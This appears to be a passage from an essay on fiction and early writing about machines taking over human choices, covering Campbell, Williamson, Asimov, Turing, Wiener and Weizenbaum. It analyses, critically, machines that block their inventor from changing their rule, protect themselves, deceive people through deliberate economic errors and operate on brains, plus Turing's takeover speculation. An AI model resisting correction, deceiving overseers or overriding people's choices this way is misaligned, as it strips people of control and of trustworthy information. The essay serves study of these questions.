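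Orwell worries most that machines will make effort pointless. The people in Wells's *Men Like Gods* are brave, strong and generous. But engineers try to make every machine safer and easier to use, and if they succeed, a pilot will eventually need no more skill or courage than a baby in a pram. Orwell asks why bravery would survive in a world without danger, or strength in a world without labour. People might exercise muscles they never needed, but he finds this as ridiculous as a stockbroker going to the office in chain mail.

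Orwell doubts that people freed from dull work will find something more interesting to do, as Wells's admirers might claim. He argues that few activities are work or play by nature, since a professional pianist may be glad to go out and dig potatoes. If a machine replaces six men digging a trench and they take up carpentry, they will find that a machine does that too. He imagines an insurance clerk who makes a table in the evenings. A factory could make a better one, and the boards come already planed and the legs already turned, so the clerk has little left to do. In a fully mechanized future, Orwell says, making a table will be "easier and duller than peeling a potato".

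The clerk could refuse the ready-made parts, but Orwell doesn't believe people will choose the harder way when an easier one is available. He lives forty miles from London and could walk there in two days with his luggage on a mule. He doesn't, because the buses passing every ten minutes would make the walk unbearable.

He is too sweeping about this. Thousands of people run marathons along routes they could travel by bus, and people still play chess although computers play it better, so people do enjoy difficulties they could avoid. But a marathon satisfies only the wish for effort. Someone who digs a well for a village also has the satisfaction of being needed, which is harder to get from a hobby once a machine can supply the water.

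Orwell's argument requires the machines to keep working, and he says there is no reason to think that machine civilization will stop of its own accord. The harm he describes also isn't quite disempowerment, because a person could control every machine in the house and still have nothing worth doing. He comes closer to Forster when he says that invention has become a habit, so that mechanization continues although few people want it and many actively don't. In Forster's story, mechanization likewise continues without the Central Committee directing it.

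Orwell says his purpose is to explain what hostile people believe, so it hardly matters whether the case is sound. He doesn't offer any of this as a reason to get rid of machines. In the next chapter he calls their distaste defensible only as an attitude of mind, because most people would die if the machines stopped.

### Whether lost skills can come back

Orwell dismissed the revival of old crafts as a spare-time hobby, calling it dilettantism. Two American science fiction writers gave the people who revive them a much more important role.

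In John W. Campbell's "The Machine" (1935), published under the name Don A. Stuart, a machine from another planet has looked after everyone on Earth since the 1950s. By the early twenty-second century most people spend their days lounging or playing games. A few grow food in soil or study old books for amusement. One of them, Tal Mason, has built a 1940s aeroplane and refined the fuel for it, though the Machine forbids people to fly in anything so dangerous. Then all the food dispensers and air cars stop, and the Machine announces that it is leaving.

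The blogger mporcius (2021) describes the Machine's reasons for leaving in detail. The beings who built it ordered it to improve people's lives. It solved all their problems, and over many generations they became ignorant and worshipped it as a god. It concluded that it wasn't really improving their lives, at least for the race as a whole, so it left them to learn to look after themselves. Now it sees the same thing happening on Earth.

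Forster's Machine stops because nobody can repair it, but Campbell's works perfectly and leaves because it decides that people would be better off without it. They have no more say in this decision than they had in anything else. The Machine reassures them that the race will survive even if many individuals die, since some of the hobbyists know how to grow food. Most people turn savage, and some resort to cannibalism.

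Mason's group does better. They reach a northern city that people abandoned in the twentieth century, repair what they find there and fight off attackers. But after a few generations their descendants move south, where they can pick food off the trees. They lose the drive to work and begin to worship the memory of the Machine, which they call "Gaht". The ending seems odd to mporcius, and it weakens the warning about machines. If fruit trees have the same effect as the Machine, Campbell is really objecting to an easy life.

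Campbell's sequels show where that complaint can lead. In "The Invaders", set three thousand years later, aliens enslave the human race, make people work hard and breed them selectively. mporcius reads Campbell as at first presenting the aliens as heroes who are restoring a degenerate species. Someone who thinks softness is the main evil can see slavery as a cure, although slaves have even less control over their lives than people fed by a machine. People regain their independence only in "Rebellion", after another three thousand years, when a human official secretly breeds people for initiative and their descendants drive the aliens out.

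Isaac Asimov was more interested in what people would do with a lost skill once they regained it. In "The Feeling of Power" (1958), people have used computers for so long that they have forgotten arithmetic. Myron Aub, a low-grade technician, rebuilds ancient computers as a hobby and finds that he can do their calculations on paper. He multiplies 17 by 23 for a general and a congressman, who check the answer on their pocket computers and suspect a trick. They begin to take him seriously when he also multiplies 5,738 by 7,239 correctly. When the president hears about it, he asks how anyone could know how a computer works, since computers have long been designed by other computers.

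In *The Feeling of Power*, Asimov is more hopeful than Forster about knowledge, because a society's machines can preserve what its people have forgotten, if somebody is curious enough to take them apart. But even after Aub's discovery, people depend on computers to know whether their arithmetic is correct. Aub knows that seven times three is twenty-one because the computer has always given that answer, and the officials use computers to check his results. If the computers had all made the same mistake, Aub would have learned it and the officials would have marked it correct.

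The officials soon find a military use for his method. Earth is at war with the planet Deneb, and each side's computers counter the other's missiles. The congressman tells the president that arithmetic by hand offers "liberation from the machine". The general wants to build ships without computers, at a tenth of the cost, and then manned missiles, because a man is easier to spare than a computer. Aub, who had hoped his hobby might benefit people, kills himself.

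Asimov can't have meant this as a serious forecast. Aub needs several sheets of paper and a long time to multiply two four-digit numbers, which is too slow to guide a missile. As satire, the story makes a fair point that having a skill is different from having control. At Aub's funeral Shuman, the programmer who discovered him, works out nine times seven in his head and enjoys the feeling of power. But the general will decide how the new skill is used, and the men he puts inside the missiles would have been safer if nobody had relearned how to multiply.

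## Williamson and Asimov: protective machines take over human choices

Forster's and Campbell's stories both end with people fending for themselves, because Forster's Machine breaks down and Campbell's goes away. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), the machines work perfectly and never leave. They follow a rule almost anyone would approve of, and by the end the people in their care have nothing left to decide. Three years later, Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" described much the same arrangement and ended with a character who thinks it may be wonderful.

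Both stories first appeared in a magazine that Campbell edited. In *Doorway Into Time*, an anthology that reprints Williamson's story, Moskowitz (1966) writes that Campbell wanted to know how new technology would change people's everyday behaviour. Williamson's story explores this by showing machines taking over one small-town household. *Astounding Science Fiction* (1947) revealed the story's point in a tagline, which said that serving and obeying mankind was good but protecting it meant destroying it.

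### How the directive spreads

Underhill sells clumsy household androids in the town of Two Rivers. One afternoon he finds a new shop selling small black robots called humanoids. Their nameplates carry their rule, the Prime Directive: "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." A single brain, Humanoid Central, controls them all from the distant planet Wing IV.

The humanoids take over work first, because it is tiring and sometimes dangerous and they do it better. They offer every home a free trial, then ask people to sign over their property in return for complete service. One of Underhill's salesmen resigns because his humanoid has told him he needn't work anymore. Underhill refuses to sign, but nobody wants the androids he sells now, and his bank calls in its loans. When he goes back to plead for more time, he finds humanoids at the bank's desks. They take his business through the bankruptcy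 court without breaking any law.

The humanoids then make the family's home safe. The new doors have no knobs, and Underhill can't work the bathroom taps, because someone might drown. His wife Aurora can no longer use her kitchen, because it has a hot stove and sharp knives, and she isn't allowed to drive. They take away her sewing needles and their son's football and skates. They won't supply wooden building blocks, which are hard and might have splinters. They confiscate Aurora's sweets because being slightly overweight shortens life.

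They also confiscate her novels, which are about unhappy people in dangerous situations. Novels can't physically injure anyone, so by now the humanoids are guarding people against unhappiness as well as injury. But by this stage their care is the main cause of people's unhappiness. Relaxing it would expose people to risk, so the humanoids change the people instead, which has no downside that they recognize. They use drugs, hypnosis and brain surgery on anyone who can't be happy under the directive. A human protector has to stop somewhere, because overprotected people become miserable and complain, but the humanoids can cure the misery directly, so it never gives them a reason to stop.

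The daughter, Gay, had dreamed of being a great musician, and the humanoids give her excellent violin lessons. She stops playing, though nobody makes her, because she could never be as good as they are.

The directive doesn't obviously require all this. It tells the humanoids to obey, yet they disobey constantly. When Underhill orders one out of his house, it replies that his wife has accepted the trial and only she can send it away. Later she asks him in tears whether they can ever get rid of the humanoids, and the one beside him answers that its function is to serve all men forever. The humanoids rank guarding above obeying, though the directive's wording doesn't. They also have a narrow idea of harm. Sensible parents let a child ride a bicycle despite the risk of a fall, because never learning to ride would also be a loss. The humanoids don't count such losses. The story shows that a kind-sounding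 rule can go badly wrong when a machine applies it without limit, but a better rule might have worked.

### Why the maker can't change the rule

Aurora's lodger, a sick old man called Sledge, turns out to be the humanoids' inventor. On Wing IV he had discovered a new physical force, which other researchers also found. One of them probably set off an explosion by accident. His country took it for an attack and struck back, and the war killed nearly everyone on the planet. Sledge decided to build machines that nobody could use for war or crime. Politicians and soldiers who hoped to loot other planets wanted machines without restrictions, so he fled and worked alone.

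By then he trusted machines more than people. He thought the worst fault of the older robots was that people could tamper with them, and he designed Central to protect the directive from human interference. He began to doubt the result only when a man broke into his office and tried to kill him. After the humanoids operated on the attacker, he lay in bed grinning and told Sledge that he liked them. Sledge then toured the planet and found people sitting idle in splendid houses. He went back to rewrite the directive so that people could take risks if they chose.

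The humanoids wouldn't let him near the controls. He had instructed them not to touch or restrict him unless he asked, but they ranked this personal immunity below the directive and ignored it. They considered anyone who wanted to change the directive, including its author, a danger to the people it protected. They also treated the attempt on his life as proof that Central needed stronger defences.

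Years later, in the rooms over Underhill's garage, the two men build a weapon to destroy Central. The humanoids know about it but let them finish, because they can use the invention as a source of power. When the weapon fails, Sledge collapses. The directive is no longer in danger, so his immunity applies again, and the humanoids stand by while he struggles for breath. They help him only after he gives up his immunity. Then they remove his memories and tell Underhill that a brain tumour had made Sledge imagine he invented them.

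Sledge's machines never malfunction. He left something out of their rule, and his lock on the rule also protected the omission. He had good reasons for the lock, since the soldiers would have been glad to change the directive. Any means of correcting a rule may also be used to corrupt it. Many countries deal with this by making their constitutions hard but not impossible to amend, and by requiring many people to agree. Sledge had lost his faith in other people and didn't consider that he might be wrong himself.

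### Williamson's crib, and the sequel

Williamson told McCaffery (1991), in *An Interview with Jack Williamson*, that he wrote the story just after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb had made people wonder what other well-meant inventions might lead to. He started from an abandoned fragment about an astronaut whose robot could stand heat, gravity and radiation far better than he could. The fragment made Williamson feel how inferior people were to machines in many ways, and he concluded that a perfect machine would be perfectly destructive.

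Williamson noticed another source only much later. He had spent his first three years on a remote ranch in the mountains of Mexico, in a house with a mud floor and curtains instead of doors. His mother was afraid of scorpions, mountain lions and kidnappers, so she kept him in a crib his father had built, long after he needed to be crawling about. Williamson said this left him with a "deep seated distrust of benevolent protection", made worse because he loved the people who were frustrating him. His mother had reason to worry, since there were scorpions on the floor, and her protection lasted only until he outgrew the crib. The humanoids have no plan to end theirs.

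Williamson wrote "With Folded Hands" without consulting Campbell, who liked it. Campbell was interested in experiments on psychic powers at Duke University, and suggested that people in the sequel might develop such powers. In *The Humanoids* (1949), the physicist Clay Forester joins a band of rebels with psychic powers and tries to reach Wing IV and change the directive. He fails, and the humanoids alter his mind. He wakes up thirty years later with no wish to resist.

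Williamson meant the novel's ending as a tragedy, told from the viewpoint of people brainwashed into believing they were happy, but many readers didn't realize this. He saw about fifty newspaper reviews and found a different interpretation of the ending in each. Stoddard (2006), in *Perfect Servants*, can't tell whether the novel's approval of the humanoids is sincere or as grimly ironic as the end of George Orwell's *1984*.

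The short story ends with Underhill terrified and aware of exactly what he has lost, but the verdict changes in the novel because it ends with a man who no longer minds. Williamson thought the ambiguity was an artistic failure, but it illustrates a real difficulty. Someone whose life has improved and someone altered to think so would both say they were happy, and nobody could tell them apart from their testimony alone.

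### Asimov's deliberate errors

In Asimov's story, four computers called Machines direct the world economy in the twenty-first century, one for each region. War and unemployment have ended. Then small problems appear. World Steel overproduces, a Mexican canal falls two months behind schedule, and output drops at the Almaden mercury mines in Spain. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, asks the Machines why, and they reply that it "admits of no explanation". Nobody can check them independently because earlier machines helped to build them, according to Shmoop's *I, Robot "The Evitable Conflict" Summary*.

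Byerley considers the possible causes. One expert tells him the Machines can't be out of order. Another says nobody could feed them false data, because they check each new figure against the rest of their data. If someone told a Machine that the average July temperature in Iowa was 57 degrees Fahrenheit, it would not answer. Byerley concludes that people must be ignoring the Machines' advice. He finds members of the Society for Humanity, a small group of powerful executives who resent taking instructions from a computer, at one trouble spot after another. He plans to outlaw the Society and require an oath from anyone taking a technical or executive post.

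Susan Calvin, an expert on the psychology of robots, tells him he has it backwards. A Machine learns how far each executive tends to depart from its advice and allows for this. If a manager always makes a tenth more steel than he should, the Machine can ask him for less and still get the right amount. Disobedience therefore can't explain the errors, so the Machines must have made them on purpose, to ease the Society's members out of important jobs. One man has lost his factory and found other work, and the company that ran the mercury mines is losing control of them.

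Asimov's robots obey the Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Calvin argues that the Machines, which work for everyone at once, have replaced "a human being" with "humanity". This protects each person less, because a Machine may now slightly harm someone if enough other people benefit. The Machines also reason that the world economy would suffer if anyone destroyed them, so they protect themselves first and quietly weaken the people most likely to try. Calvin thinks they won't explain themselves because the truth would hurt people's pride and make them unhappy.

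Nobody voted for the new law or even heard about it. Byerley objects that Calvin doesn't know any of this, and she admits she is guessing, based on a lifetime's work with robots. Her guess is very hard to test, because Byerley would have seen the same unexplained loss and refusal to discuss it if a Machine had ruined the man with the factory by mistake. Calvin interprets the silence as kindness because she already believes the Machines are kind.

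She accepts the outcome because she thinks people never controlled their future anyway. It always depended on climate, war and economic forces that they didn't understand, and now at least the Machines understand those forces. She doesn't know whether the Machines will choose a farming society with fewer people, one huge city, a caste system or something else. When Byerley calls this horrible, she answers, "Perhaps how wonderful!", because people need never fight another war.

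### The same structure, judged differently

Stoddard points out that the humanoids and the Machines follow nearly the same rules. The Prime Directive doesn't mention self-preservation, but the humanoids, like the Machines, defend themselves because they couldn't protect anyone if they were destroyed. Both accept a small injury to one person to prevent a greater one to others. Both take away their opponents' livelihoods without violence, and both hide the truth from people to keep them content.

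Stoddard attributes the opposite verdicts to politics, reading both kinds of machine as symbols of the planned economy, which Asimov welcomed and Williamson distrusted. In *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, he celebrates the Prometheus Hall of Fame award that Williamson's story won from the Libertarian Futurist Society in 2018. But Williamson was less of a libertarian than this suggests, since he told McCaffery that total freedom could be as destructive as total control. The comparison with government also has an important flaw, because American voters who disliked the New Deal could elect a Congress to repeal it, while nobody can vote out the humanoids or the Machines.

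Each story's point of view probably matters as much as its politics. Asimov's readers follow a fireside conversation between two distinguished people who have not lost their jobs. They never meet the man with the factory, whose account might sound much like Underhill's. Williamson chose a salesman whose business the humanoids destroy on arrival. Someone bedridden, or a miner with a bad chest, would have had a better impression of the humanoids.

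But the humanoids take over every small decision, down to opening a door, whereas Asimov's Machines run the economy and leave people free to cook and play the violin. The Machines can't replace the men who buy cotton by feeling a tuft of it, because nobody can say exactly what those men are feeling for. Unlike the humanoids, they also don't operate on anyone's brain. This makes Asimov's story harder to answer, because a reader can reject the humanoids for the surgery alone.

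### What safe and contented people have lost

Butler had already imagined people living as contentedly as domestic animals. If Calvin is right about the Machines, and people under them are safe, comfortable and on the whole happy, there are reasons to doubt that they have lost something important. Before the humanoids, the people of Wing IV ran their own affairs, and a mistaken retaliation killed nearly all of them, including children who had never decided anything. If the Machines prevent one war like that, they save far more choices than they take away, because the dead can't choose. Most people also accept some protection against their own wishes, such as laws on seat belts and prescription drugs. And the ordinary person gives up very little in Asimov's world, since someone like a bus driver in Ottawa never had any say over the price of steel.

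This is a good argument, and it refutes the view that people should keep control whatever the consequences. But it doesn't show that they had to give up so much, because advisory machines that people could overrule might also have prevented most of the wars.

Calvin's claim that people never had control is weaker. A drought can ruin a farmer, but it can't study his plans for a well and make them fail. People have gained some power over droughts, diseases and financial panics by learning how they work. The Machines are harder to resist because they study the people who oppose them, and Calvin tells Byerley that any move he makes against the Society will run into trouble.

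Some people would add that making decisions is part of a good life, whatever the results. Early in Williamson's story, Underhill whistles while he mends a sagging screen on the kitchen door. The humanoids could give him a perfect door, and with surgery they could probably make him just as cheerful. People who think that only feelings matter would say he had then lost nothing, while others would say he had lost the chance to do the mending himself, which he enjoyed. Neither story settles this, and philosophers still disagree about it.

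But even someone who cares only about happiness has reason to worry about mistakes. Sledge saw a flaw in his rule and wanted to fix it, but couldn't. The Machines rewrote their own rule, and if they got it wrong, they won't tell anyone. A carer that is right today may be wrong in fifty years, when circumstances have changed, and people who can't correct it will have to live with the result. Like insurance, the ability to correct it is valuable even if they never use it.

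People in these stories can't leave, either. The humanoids intend to bring their service to every inhabited planet, and when Underhill's son runs away, they bring him back. If people were free to go, the number who stayed would be some evidence of how good the care was. Defenders of the humanoids could reply that a colony of people who left might build the kind of weapon that destroyed Wing IV and use it on everyone else. That risk would justify inspecting the colony for weapons, but not banning harmless activities such as playing the violin.

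Finally, it is hard to say what the people have agreed to. Aurora accepts a free trial before she knows what it involves. Sledge gives up his immunity when he can hardly breathe. The Machines' subjects don't know that there is anything to consent to. In each case the machines control the information or circumstances on which consent depends, and with surgery they control the person consenting. Satisfaction is weak evidence even without surgery, since people give high ratings to some of the AI conversations that researchers judge disempowering. A survey would count Underhill as satisfied when, on the drive home from visiting Sledge in hospital, he assures the humanoid at the wheel that he is perfectly happy and that it won't have to operate on him.

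## Turing, Wiener and Weizenbaum: decisions handed to machines escape human judgement

Williamson and Asimov didn't have to explain how their fictional machines worked. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Joseph Weizenbaum understood real computers, and they based their warnings on what those computers did or what their designers could plausibly build next.

### Turing's machine and its schoolmaster

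Turing's *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) questioned the belief, common at the time, that nobody could build a machine to think for them. He gave the talk on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme from Manchester on which a panel discussed each guest's presentation.

Most of the talk is about how to build a machine that learns. The machine would keep a record of everything people had said to it and every move it had made in games such as chess. To make a choice, it would look up what it had done in similar situations and whether the outcome was good or bad. A schoolmaster would teach it the difference with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. Turing suggested that the schoolmaster should know no details of the machine's inner workings, and that the mechanic who built it should take no part in the teaching. He meant this separation only as a precaution against a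 mechanic who might cheat by building the answers in, and didn't expect it to be used in early experiments. But it shows he thought a person could train an intelligent machine without understanding how it worked.

Turing gives the warning only in the last few sentences. Once machine thinking had started, he says, it would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines wouldn't die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*. He adds that intellectuals who feared for their jobs were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines.

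Turing's "therefore" depends on a step he doesn't explain, from being more intelligent to having control. The best chess player in a club doesn't get control of the club's money by being clever. Somebody has to hand it over, or the player has to take it, and Turing doesn't describe machines doing either. Perhaps he relied on *Erewhon* to fill the gap, since Butler had at least explained why competing owners would go on adopting better machines. Turing also wasn't sure that people would lose control. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, another BBC talk that year, he considered the possibility that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Even then, he said, people should feel greatly humbled as a species.

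Scholars disagree about how seriously Turing meant this remark. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, called it "comic-strip stuff" in 2004. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot thought in 2015 that Turing was gently mocking people's panic about machines, though with a serious edge. The remark can also be read as satire of intellectuals rather than of humanity in general. Turing returned to the theme every year from 1947 to 1951. In a 1947 lecture, he said that computers would eventually take over from the "masters" who planned their work as well as from the "servants" who fed them cards. In 1948, he wrote that intellectual people were as unwilling as anyone to admit that they might have rivals, and had more to lose.

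The satirical reading seems most convincing because it explains why Turing could joke about the machines while working hard to make them possible. On this reading, he wasn't trying to stop anyone from building them. His 1951 talk is good evidence that someone who understood computers took Butler's outcome seriously, though not that he dreaded it.

### What came out of the checkers program

Wiener meant his 1960 paper, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, to alarm people. It begins by attacking the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. People took this to mean that they could always intervene in what machines did, and they used it to dismiss Butler. Wiener accepted that the machines of Butler's time were far less hazardous because they supplied only power, but the machines of 1960 also did some thinking and communicating.

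Wiener's main evidence was a checkers program that IBM had developed. Checkers has too many possible continuations for a player to examine them all, so the program estimated how good each move was. In the simplest version, the programmer chooses some features of a position, such as the number of pieces and how freely they can move, and gives each a weight. The program multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results and plays the move with the highest total.

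Suppose, with invented numbers, that a move wins one piece but leaves the player with three fewer possible moves. If a piece has a weight of 5 and a possible move has a weight of 1, the move scores 5 − 3 = 2, and the program favors it. If a possible move has a weight of 2, the score is 5 − 6 = −1, and the program avoids it. The same tricks always work against a program with fixed weights. A learning program periodically stops to review its past games and find which weights are most closely associated with winning. Wiener says that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the program could clearly beat its programmer.

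The programmer had put in the features and the method of adjusting the weights, but not the final weights. He probably couldn't have supplied those, since he was the weaker player. Wiener concluded that such machines escape from the "completely effective control" of their makers. The programmer still had some control, since he could switch the machine off, but he could no longer tell from his own instructions how it would play. The program remained clumsy at the end of a game, when few pieces were left, because it used the same strategy throughout.

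Arthur Samuel, who had written the program, disagreed with Wiener in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote, in a passage that Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reprints. He argued that a machine has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, produces only what people have put into it. Any intentions it seems to have, he wrote, are the programmer's own or derive from them by rules the programmer specified.

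Samuel and Wiener were partly arguing about different things. Someone who types two 100-digit numbers into a calculator has, in Samuel's sense, put the answer in, but has no idea what it is. Samuel was right that the checkers program had no will, but Wiener's argument requires only that programmers can't foresee where their rules will lead, and the program that beat Samuel at checkers was a fair example. Samuel wasn't persuaded. In later comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he still wrote of Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation".

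Samuel's objection is stronger against Wiener's comparison of machines to slaves, because a checkers program, unlike a slave, has no wishes of its own. Wiener says that slaveholders want a slave who is both intelligent enough to help them and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience don't go together. He imagines a clever Greek philosopher, owned by a less intelligent Roman, who often directs his master's actions. In the same way, he thinks, the domination that Butler foresaw comes nearer as machines become more capable.

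A clever servant creates a difficulty for his master even if the servant has no wishes of his own. If the Roman works through every problem himself before following the Greek's advice, he gains little from owning a philosopher. If he follows advice he can't check, the Greek is in effect making the decisions. The Roman could judge the advice by its results, as patients often judge doctors. That works for decisions that recur and do limited harm when they go wrong, but not for deciding whether to start a war.

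### Understanding that arrives too late

Wiener allows that people may eventually be able to understand everything a machine does. He worries that a machine can finish its task long before they understand it, so their criticism comes too late to matter. He gives the example of a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react, even though the brakes may be in perfect order.

Wiener makes the same point by comparison with locomotor ataxia. Unlike paralysed patients, people with this disease may have sound muscles and motor nerves, but they can't stand up because they get no information about the position of their bodies. Similarly, the owner of a very fast machine may have a working off switch but no way of knowing when to use it.

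Wiener's business example is a bottle factory that someone has programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt because he has a huge stock of bottles he can't sell by the time he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day and sells 6,000, and the owner finds out after 180 days:

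unsold bottles = (10,000 − 6,000) × 180 = 720,000

If he had counted the stock every week, he would have found the problem with only 28,000 bottles left over. If he buys a machine that makes 20,000 bottles a day, while sales and the delay stay the same, the surplus rises from 4,000 to 14,000 bottles a day, and after 180 days he has 2,520,000. Doubling the machine's speed has made the surplus three and a half times as large. An owner who speeds up production has to check much more often to keep the same control.

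The factory example is weaker in one respect, because the owner's delay comes from poor bookkeeping. The factory is easy to understand, and he could have discovered the problem by walking into the warehouse. A weekly count would have saved him, though not every delay is so easy to fix. The checkers programmer couldn't have predicted the program's play however carefully he kept records.

The owner could also have given the factory a better goal, such as making only as many bottles as he could sell. Then there would have been no surplus, however late he looked. Wiener had already made this argument in 1949, in an article he drafted for the *New York Times*, which never printed it. According to Pessimists Archive, he warned that machines would do what people asked even when people should have asked for something else. The 1960 paper illustrates this with stories of magic, including W. W. Jacobs's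 "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200. An official then arrives from the factory where his son works to tell him that the machinery has killed the young man and that the company is sending £200 in consolation.

Wiener says that magic in such tales is literal-minded. That fits the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water until it nearly drowns him, but it fits poorly with another of Wiener's examples, the genie in the *Arabian Nights* who has vowed to kill whoever frees him. That genie is malicious, and more careful wording would not have helped the fisherman. The broom is closer to the machines Wiener had in mind, since it does harm while carrying out its only instruction.

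Wiener worried most about war. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would help decide when to launch missiles. They couldn't learn from real nuclear wars, because enough wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. They would have to learn from war games, which need rules for who has won. If those rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing everything the country cared about, including its own survival.

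This kind of disaster happens only when a machine has the wrong goal, acts too fast for people to correct it, and does damage that is hard to undo. In the bottle factory, only the goal is wrong, so a careful owner could save it. A missile launch may meet all three conditions. Wiener therefore limited his warning to machines that people couldn't interfere with once they had started. He said people had better be quite sure they had given such a machine the purpose they really wanted. This advice is hard to follow because people often discover what they wanted only when they see the result of asking for something else.

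### Why Weizenbaum would refuse even a good machine

Joseph Weizenbaum argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people should not hand over certain decisions even to a machine that makes them well. Slower machines with better goals would therefore not meet his objection, though they would address most of Wiener's worries.

He came to this partly through ELIZA, his conversation program of the 1960s. Weizenbaum (1966) explained how it worked in *A Computer Program for the Study of Natural Language Communication Between Man and Machine*. The program looks for a keyword in what the user types, splits the sentence according to a pattern, and builds a reply from the pieces. Given "It seems that you hate me", it can take the word between "you" and "me" and reply "What makes you think I hate you". If it finds no keyword, it makes an empty remark or returns to something the user typed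 earlier. Its best-known set of rules imitated a psychotherapist.

*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that Weizenbaum never intended ELIZA as a chatbot and did nothing to spread it. He hadn't expected users to react as they did. He wrote in his 1966 paper that some were very hard to convince that ELIZA wasn't human, in a passage that appears in Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*. According to Korducki, his secretary reportedly asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Weizenbaum later wrote that even brief use of such a simple program could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

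That was too strong a conclusion to draw from the secretary's request, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary, without mistaking it for a person. But ELIZA did show that people will confide in a program that understands nothing. In 1966, Weizenbaum had written that once a program is explained in plain language, "its magic crumbles away" and the observer sees a collection of procedures, each quite comprehensible.

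By 1976, he no longer thought this was true of large programs, which he believed nobody understood any longer. Rosenberg (1980), in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a thesis that Weizenbaum supervised, describes how people add to a system and alter it until it has no identifiable author. Whether a system is comprehensible also depends on the person. An airline's reservation system may be clear to the clerk who uses it every day and baffling to the analyst who has to modify it. The people who rely on such a system can either redo its work themselves or accept its answers uncritically. In a 1972 article that Rosenberg quotes, Weizenbaum wrote that responsibility had "altogether evaporated", because no human being was answerable any longer for the machine's output.

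This problem is worse than the one Wiener described in 1960, because the driver who hits the wall at least finds out what went wrong, while the users of a program that nobody understands may never find out. Such a program resembles Forster's Machine, whose engineers each know only their own part, but Weizenbaum was writing about software already in use.

Weizenbaum wanted to keep computers away from court cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning, among other things, according to University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn't do*. One reason is that large programs are hard to understand, but it can't be the only one, since ELIZA was simple and he objected to machine psychotherapy too. *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976) gives another. He set no limit on how intelligent a computer might become, but he thought its intelligence would always be alien to some human concerns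 because it would learn from different experiences than people do. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects. Even if their symptoms went away, he wouldn't call that a cure in any reasonable sense.

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, found the book exasperating. In a draft review, McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum's position was hard to pin down because he made extreme statements and later contradicted them. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) pointed out that people who can't see, hear or speak can develop a view of the world surprisingly similar to other people's, despite having very different experiences. He thought it too early to work on a computer psychotherapist, but asked whether it would be immoral to try one with medicine's usual checks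 for effectiveness and side effects. He also objected to Weizenbaum calling some research "obscene", and asked how a "poor AI graduate student" could be sure of not committing an obscenity.

McCarthy's comparison with deaf-blind people is weaker than he thought, because they grow up in human bodies, get hungry, feel pain and usually have families, so they share most of the experience that matters here. His demand for tests is a better argument. A trial could test whether patients of a machine therapist come to see themselves as objects, and if they didn't, Weizenbaum would lose his main objection to machine therapy.

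Courts are a harder case. Suppose, again with invented figures, that human judges wrongly convict 20 of every 1,000 defendants, and a program would wrongly convict 10. To keep human judges, Weizenbaum would have to accept ten more wrongful convictions for every 1,000 defendants. He could answer that a defendant can ask a judge for reasons and appeal against them, and that a society can remove bad judges. These protections are valuable, but they would count against the program only if nobody could explain its verdicts or take responsibility for them.

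McCarthy also replied to this kind of worry, writing that when someone puts wrong assumptions into a computer and gets wrong answers, the assumptions are to blame, not rationality. This is sensible when people can find the assumptions, but Weizenbaum argued that in large programs they often can't.

In his review of Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Lederberg found a mixture of "well-reasoned analysis and passionate pleading". Sarasin (2022), rereading the book more than forty years after it appeared, found it sweeping and contradictory. Both descriptions seem fair. Weizenbaum never gave a clear rule for which decisions people should keep, but the lack of one doesn't make it safe to hand all of them to machines.

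### Wiener's time lag in 2026

Wiener expected machines to finish tasks long before people understood how they had done them. This happened in mathematics in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic's AI system, Claude, had found the proof, as Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge had guided the approach, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

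The Lean and Mathlib communities reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that the proof was 17 million lines long. Reading it at one line every ten seconds, for eight hours every day, would take about 16 years. Requiring mathematicians to understand the proof before accepting it would have caused a delay as bad as any Wiener feared.

They didn't have to, because the proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The checker accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, regardless of why the proof works or how anyone found it. Because computers did the checking, the Lean community could certify the proof the day after its release, following several independent checks.

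Wiener treated understanding a machine as the way to control it, but people could do without most of that understanding when Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. They still had to trust the proof checker and read the theorem's statement to make sure it was the Riemann hypothesis and not something similar. That was manageable because mathematicians had agreed for more than a century on what the hypothesis means. The proof also did no damage while people caught up with it, because it didn't control anything such as missile launches or warehouse stock.

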